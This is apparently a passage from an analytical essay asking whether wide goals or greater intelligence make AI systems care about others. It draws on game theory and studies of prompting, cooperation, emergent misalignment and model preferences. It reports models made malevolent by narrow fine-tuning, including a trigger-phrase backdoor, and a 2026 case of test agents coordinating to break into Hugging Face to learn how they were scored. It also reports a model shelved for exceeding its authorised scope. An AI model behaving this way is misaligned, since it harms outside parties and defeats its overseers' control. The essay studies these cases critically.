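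Another version of the selection argument imagines superintelligent agents competing. An agent devoted to paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip, which is suited to human desks, every time it revises its understanding of physics. A rival that simply values becoming more intelligent doesn't have to do this, which may give it an advantage. Over time, the winners might come to want the things that help any agent win for their own sake. People who make this argument expect the winners to pursue more intelligence, but don't expect them to be kind to us.

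Critics reply that defenders of the orthogonality thesis never said competition would favour all goals equally. They also point out that a paperclip maximizer might only have to win once. After defeating its rivals, it would face less pressure to change, though it might still have to guard against new ones.

A paperclip maximizer could also avoid much of the disadvantage by putting all its resources into growth and making no paperclips until its rivals were gone. A benevolent agent would find waiting harder, because the beings it cares about need help now. Suppose two agents could each increase their resources by 10 percent a year, but the benevolent one spends a tenth of that growth on helping others and so grows by 9 percent. After 100 years its rival has about two and a half times its resources ((1.10/1.09)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5), and after 500 years nearly a hundred times. The benevolent agent would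 fall behind in this sort of competition unless its kindness won it enough allies to make up the difference.

Bostrom graphs intelligence and values as perpendicular axes, meaning that they can vary independently. At the opposite extreme, all minds would come to want the same things as they grew more intelligent. Some alignment researchers take a middle position. They think the axes are oblique, so that growing intelligence changes what a mind wants without leading every mind to the same goal.

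Consistency gives one reason to believe this. Suppose a simple machine prefers copper to tin, tin to zinc and zinc to copper. A trader could repeatedly charge it a small fee to swap the metal it has for one it prefers, until it had no money left. A more intelligent machine would notice and change its preferences.

Goals also depend on concepts, which can turn out to be mistaken. A machine that wanted to stop ships from sailing off the edge of the world would need a new goal once it learned that the world is round. The concept of a paperclip might cause similar trouble for a machine that understood the world as fields and particles, since nothing in physics marks where a paperclip ends. A mind that valued itself above an exact copy might conclude that there was no relevant difference between them.

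If these examples are typical, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is probably false, because some goals would be harder than others for an intelligent mind to keep. But none of the pressures clearly favors kindness. Someone can consistently rank every possible world by how much misery it contains. "Person" has vague boundaries too, especially if minds can copy themselves, so a machine that began with concern for people might decide that people were the wrong things to care about. Partial entanglement gives us some reason to hope that a paperclip maximizer's goals would change, but about as much reason to worry that a benevolent machine's goals would change too.

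### Cooperation over long horizons

An agent may also have reasons to treat others well that don't depend on its values. Game theorists study these reasons with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These numbers can measure whatever the agents want, so a paperclip maximizer's payoffs could be tonnes of paperclips.

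In a single round, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Repeating the game can change this. Suppose both agents start by cooperating, and each will defect forever if the other ever defects. Let *d* be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It might be low because the agent is impatient or because the game is likely to end soon. Cooperating forever is worth

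3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

If the agent defects now, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. With a weight of 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. With a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

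This is good support for a link between long horizons and decent behaviour. An agent that plans for centuries gives the future a weight close to 1, so it has much more to lose from a broken relationship than an agent that plans for an afternoon. But patience only makes cooperation possible. If the other agent always defects, even a very patient agent does best to defect too, so two patient agents can keep defecting forever.

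The calculation also assumes that each agent can punish the other. Let *p* be what the stronger agent gets in each round after it defects. Full retaliation keeps *p* at 1. If the weaker agent can retaliate only partly, *p* is higher, and the same steps show that the stronger agent will cooperate only if *d* ≥ 2/(5 − *p*).

| Stronger agent's payoff in each round after it defects | Weight on the future needed for cooperation |
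|---|---|
| 1 (full retaliation) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 (no retaliation) | No weight is enough |

In the last row, the stronger agent gets 5 in every round if it exploits the weaker one and 3 in every round if it cooperates. There is no longer a threshold, because exploitation pays more at every level of patience. Greater patience increases exploitation's total advantage, which is 2/(1 − *d*), or 4 when *d* is 0.5, 20 when it is 0.9 and 200 when it is 0.99.

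A new superintelligence might start near the top of the table, because it would need people to run power stations and repair its hardware. As it built robots to do this work, people would lose their power to retaliate and it would move down the table. Wider goals would add to the problem, because an agent whose plans affect distant planets and future centuries will affect many beings who can't retaliate, including some who haven't been born.

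Reputation might protect some of the weak. A machine that betrayed them could find that stronger machines refused to trust it, and it might never be sure that none of those machines was watching. This would restore some of the deterrent against defecting. But it would protect the weak only if the stronger machines cared how the weak were treated, or took that treatment as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. Local merchants, for example, may still do business with a man who cheats only tourists, because they don't expect him to cheat them.

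Concern gives an agent a different reason to cooperate. Suppose it adds *w* times the other agent's payoff to its own, where *w* measures how much it cares. If the other agent can't retaliate, exploitation is worth 5 to it, because the victim gets 0, and cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w*, because each gets 3. Cooperation is at least as good when *w* is two-thirds or more. A bodhisattva who cares about the other being as much as herself has a *w* of 1, so she prefers cooperation by 6 to 5, even in the last round and even if nobody will find out. A paperclip maximizer has a *w* of 0 and cooperates only when that raises its own payoff.

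An agent that cares about another and an agent that only finds the other useful can behave identically for a long time. A farmer who is fond of a cow and a farmer who only wants her milk will both feed her and call the vet when she is ill, and the difference may not appear until she stops giving milk. Even then, fondness may not be enough to save her. Similarly, an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight *w* of 0.5 has some real concern for the other, but it still values exploitation (5) more than cooperation (4.5).

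## What do experiments and incidents with AI systems show?

To test directly whether wide goals lead to concern, researchers would have to widen an AI system's goals, leave its abilities and the rest of its training unchanged, and check whether it became kinder. So far they have changed other things, such as the instructions a model receives, the examples it learns from, or how much it reasons before it acts. The systems they studied also learned their values from human writing and from companies' training, so any kindness may come entirely from those sources rather than from the breadth of their goals. The results still help answer two easier questions: whether people can build care into a machine, and whether care grows with capability by itself.

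### Prompts that ask a model to care

Laukkonen and colleagues tested their four Buddhist principles on GPT-4o, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that OpenAI released in 2024. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of harmful requests on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o answered each request seven times, once without extra text and six times with it. In the text for boundless care, they told the model to put the relief of suffering first and to treat every being's suffering as its "own signal of misalignment". GPT-4o then graded all the answers out of 100.

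| Text added to the request | Mean score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Questioning one's assumptions first | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The gain from emptiness alone could easily be chance (p = 0.19), but the other gains are too large to be chance. To compare gains across different tests, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Here the standard deviation was about 16 points, so the gain from all four principles has an effect size of about 0.96. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random answer from the contemplative set would score higher than a random answer from the ordinary set about three times in four.

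Much of the gain may come from style. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 percent of the grade, so if those three scores rose by 38 points and nothing else changed, the total would rise by about 15 (0.4 × 38 ≈ 15). In one request, a student wanted help cheating in a test the next day. Without extra text, GPT-4o refused in a single sentence. With the text for boundless care, it sympathised with the student's stress and suggested honest ways to prepare. The second answer is kinder, but neither answer helped the student cheat. The difference was more important when a user asked for the easiest way to attack someone's character. The ordinary answer gave some advice along with a warning, while the contemplative one steered the user towards an open conversation.

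The only control was the request with no added text. Some of the added texts included instructions to do things that counted towards the grade, such as acknowledging uncertainty and showing compassion. A plain instruction of the same length to be careful, honest and kind might have worked just as well, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the Buddhist ideas contributed. GPT-4o also graded its own answers and may have favoured its own style. Laukkonen and colleagues call the test a pilot and hope to move from prompts to methods that change the model itself.

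The experiment changed only GPT-4o's instructions, not its abilities or trained values. The new instructions were both wider and kinder, because they called for compassion towards everyone. To separate the effects of width and kindness, researchers could compare "relieve every being's suffering" with "relieve this user's suffering", or with an equally wide instruction unrelated to welfare.

A later version of the paper, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, adds a test with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It reports that contemplative prompts increased cooperation and the players' joint reward, with an effect size above 7. Effects that large almost never occur in studies of people, but they are easier to get from a language model because running one model many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning a hundred people, so the answers may vary very little. For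 example, if a model cooperates in about 2 rounds out of 10 with one prompt and 9 out of 10 with another, the effect size is 7 when repeated runs typically differ by one round, but only about 2.3 when they typically differ by three, although the average change in behaviour is the same.

Prompts with no Buddhist content can also change how a model plays. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money, to test whether GPT models could act on prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness. Giving GPT-3.5, a much older model, an altruistic or selfish role changed how much it cooperated, although its abilities stayed the same. This suggests that a contemplative prompt may work by giving the model a kind character to act out, which a user could replace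 with a selfish one in the next message.

### Softmax and organic alignment

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video-streaming company Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, wants care to develop during training. He started the company Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. According to Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*, it opened with ten people as part research lab and part business. The founders call their approach "organic alignment". Shear thinks the same principles govern how any group of intelligent learners aligns, whether ants in a colony, people on a team or cells in a body.

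In *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Shear argues that attempts to control and steer AI are fatally flawed. He would rather teach AI systems to care about humans as humans naturally do, and he wants them to be able to refuse harmful requests. The ability to refuse is useful, but it isn't a sign of care, because a paperclip maximizer would also refuse a request that left it with fewer paperclips.

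Softmax uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs act in a shared simulated world and learn from the rewards they receive. Its open-source project, Metta, named after the Buddhist word for loving-kindness, places agents in simple grid worlds and explores how social ties such as kinship affect cooperation, partly by letting agents share rewards. If an agent receives 40 percent of its neighbour's reward, the designers have set *w*, the last section's weight on the other agent's payoff, to 0.4. If the agent then learns to help its neighbour, it is responding to a reward that the designers chose, and it may still value the neighbour only as a means to that reward.

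*Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of a June 2025 interview, reports that Shear distinguishes whether a system has the capacity to align from whether it does. The argument from wide goals tends to treat these as one question. The summary also compares Softmax's approach to pharmaceutical research, where discovery comes first, and says the company had no near-term business model. At that stage, Softmax was offering a hypothesis and a way to study it.

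A critic could accept all of Shear's examples and still doubt that they lead to care for humans. Ants cooperate closely within a colony but will kill ants from neighboring colonies. To show that its agents had learned more than cooperation within their group, Softmax would need to introduce an outsider who shares no rewards with them and can't retaliate, then check whether they give up anything to spare it. If they did, the result would support Shear's claim about training in groups, but it wouldn't be evidence about wide goals unless Softmax also compared agents whose goals differed in scope.

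### Reasoning and cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models that reason better cooperated less, whereas we might expect them to cooperate more if care grew with intelligence. In one game, each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a pool. The pooled points are doubled and divided equally among the players. In a group of four, contributing loses a player 50 points but gains the group 100 overall. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20 percent of the time.

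OpenAI trained the two models differently in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But Li and Shirado also changed how much a single model reasoned. When they had GPT-4o think through five or six steps first, it cooperated about half as often. Asking it to reflect on its choice reduced cooperation by 58 percent. Contemplative prompts also ask for reflection, yet they raised cooperation. Reflection probably makes a model act more consistently on whatever considerations it is reflecting on, whether those are points or other beings' welfare.

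More recent models behave similarly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation among AI agents and cites several studies in which stronger reasoners cooperated less. In its own experiments, recent models consistently defected when a dilemma was played only once, whether or not reasoning was switched on.

These experiments, which varied reasoning or compared models, are evidence against a simple link between capability and cooperation, but they provide less evidence about concern. Defecting scores higher in a single round, so a model that takes the points as its goal is playing well. Doctor and colleagues could also object that nobody suffers when an imaginary player loses 50 points. Even a kind person may play Monopoly ruthlessly. Watching the same models make choices that affected someone's health or savings would be more revealing, though researchers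 would need a safe way to make the consequences believable.

### Models that narrow training made malevolent

Experimenters can also change a model's values while leaving most of its abilities intact. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with hidden security flaws. The examples said nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malevolent answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice.

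The controls help to explain why. The researchers trained another copy on secure code and found no such change. They trained a third copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy didn't become malevolent either. Since the insecure code was the same, the apparent intention behind it must have made the difference. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model gave malevolent answers mostly when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without the phrase could have thought it harmless.

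This comes close to the operation that Armstrong imagined, in which someone replaces a charity worker's aim and leaves her skills in place. A few thousand examples changed how a model answered moral questions, but it could still write programs and hold a conversation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. It also identified a pattern of activity inside the model, associated with toxic characters, that largely controlled the misalignment.

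Capability may affect how strongly the training spreads, but it doesn't seem to prevent the spread. Betley and colleagues saw almost no effect in the smaller, weaker GPT-4o-mini. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later used other kinds of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, and produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Neither result suggests that greater intelligence better protects a model.

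The experiments do show a connection between values. A model that learns to deceive programmers also learns to recommend tyranny, presumably because human writing links the two. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the work of Betley and colleagues as a reason to think that the effects of training a model to be helpful might spread just as broadly. They may be right, but care acquired this way would come from the training examples and the human writing behind them.

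It is also unclear whether such a model has malevolent goals or is only playing a villain. It may recommend slavery in one answer, give a harmless recipe in the next, and do nothing to bring slavery about. Its stated wish is wide, since it covers all of humanity, but care as striving also requires some effort towards the result. To find a wide malevolent goal in this sense, researchers would have to see a model pursue one over many steps and around obstacles.

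### Preferences that grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of stable goals in language models. They described hundreds of possible outcomes, such as receiving money or saving people from illness, and asked the models to choose between two at a time. They then tried to predict the choices by giving each outcome a score, with the preferred outcome in each pair usually scoring higher. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, the chance of finding preferences that ran in a circle, like the simple machine's among copper, tin and zinc, fell below 1 percent.

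The preferences were consistent but not impartial. The researchers estimated exchange rates by varying how many people each outcome would save. GPT-4o's choices implied it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A bodhisattva would reject that rate, and OpenAI, which never set out to teach it, presumably would too. In terms of the weighted sum from the discussion of no-self, the model gave the people of different countries very different weights, and greater scale did not make the weights more equal.

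The method has drawn criticism because it forces a choice. Someone who values two lives equally still has to pick one, so a small habit, such as choosing the first option, can look like a moral view. Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about values still varied a great deal with minor changes in format. In a case study on the value of lives, they argued that the unequal values depended heavily on denying the model a neutral answer.

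Both sides could be partly right. A model can lean slightly but consistently towards one group when it has to choose, yet stay neutral when it is allowed to. A teacher might say she treats all her pupils alike but call on the boys slightly more often. Her bias is real and may affect her pupils, but it would be absurd to conclude that she would sacrifice ten girls for one boy. An exchange rate calculated from many forced choices may likewise exaggerate how strongly a model favours one group.

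Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable. This might seem to help critics of the orthogonality thesis, since we would expect it if all capable minds were heading towards the same values, but similar training could also explain it. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so more capable models could agree more because they learn the same material more accurately, including its errors. Mazeika and colleagues suggest shared training data as an explanation. They also used fine-tuning to move a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which shows that its abilities did not fix its values.

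One part of the study comes close to measuring goal scope, because it gives a rough measure of how far a model's preferences reach in time. The researchers asked models to choose between money now and more money later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, so distant payoffs keep some of their weight. Testing whether this reach is linked to concern for others would require changing it in otherwise similar models and then measuring how they weigh other people's welfare.

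### The Hugging Face attack and a shelved release

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their computer security skills. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

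The agents cooperated on a large scale and treated an outside company as a means to their shared aim. Critics of organic alignment would worry about this behaviour, although OpenAI had not trained these agents by Softmax's method. About 500 agents didn't take part, but that alone isn't evidence of concern for Hugging Face, since they may have been busy elsewhere.

Someone who believes that wide goals bring care can reasonably answer that these agents had a narrow goal. They were numerous and had great reach, but they were trying to work out how a test is scored, and on Levin's measure that aim would give them a small cognitive light cone. The attack is therefore not a counterexample to the view, though it makes it harder to believe that capability alone brings care, because the agents showed considerable skill without much regard for others.

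OpenAI had further trouble in September, when it dropped the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning what it had permission to do. This is different from the scope of its goals. A cleaner who reads the letters on your desk exceeds his authority even if his only goal is to pass ten minutes.

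Exceeding one's authority can also be kind. A nurse might break a hospital rule to get a patient a blanket, and a fully obedient machine would help a cruel owner. The failed tests therefore don't show how much concern GPT-6.1 Astra had for anyone. They do suggest that OpenAI could not count on a model to behave as people wanted just because it was more capable. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly warn of a dangerous phase in which an AI surpasses humans in many areas but lacks the wisdom or ethical maturity to use its abilities responsibly. That phase could not occur if compassion always increased along with intelligence.

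### How to vary goal scope alone

The attack and the shelved release had no comparison group. Nobody ran the same agents with wider goals to see whether they would have left Hugging Face alone. A researcher could make that kind of comparison with a simpler task.

Suppose she starts with several identical copies of a model and trains them to run warehouses. One copy is responsible for a single warehouse for a day, and another for a thousand warehouses for ten years. Each is rewarded only for delivering parcels on time. She then gives each copy a chance to prevent an injury to a passer-by, but doing so would delay 1 percent of its parcels. The passer-by will never order anything, and nobody will learn what the copy chose. If the copies with wider goals prevented the injury more often, that would be evidence for a link between the scope of a model's goals and its concern for others.

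All the copies would start with values learned from human writing, so many of them might help the passer-by whatever their goals. The comparison would still work, because the copies would share those values and differ in the scope of their goals. A bigger difficulty is that running a thousand warehouses for ten years takes more planning than running one for a day, so the training could also make the second copy more capable. To correct for this, the researcher could give the first copy equally difficult puzzles about its single warehouse, then check that both copies plan equally well on a new task.

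She would also need to know which goal each copy had learned. Rewarding an agent for moving parcels might teach it to value moving parcels for its own sake, or to value the reward, in which case it would rather tamper with the counter. Only the first goal would extend across a thousand warehouses. To find out which goal each copy had, she could give it an easy way to raise the count without moving any parcels.
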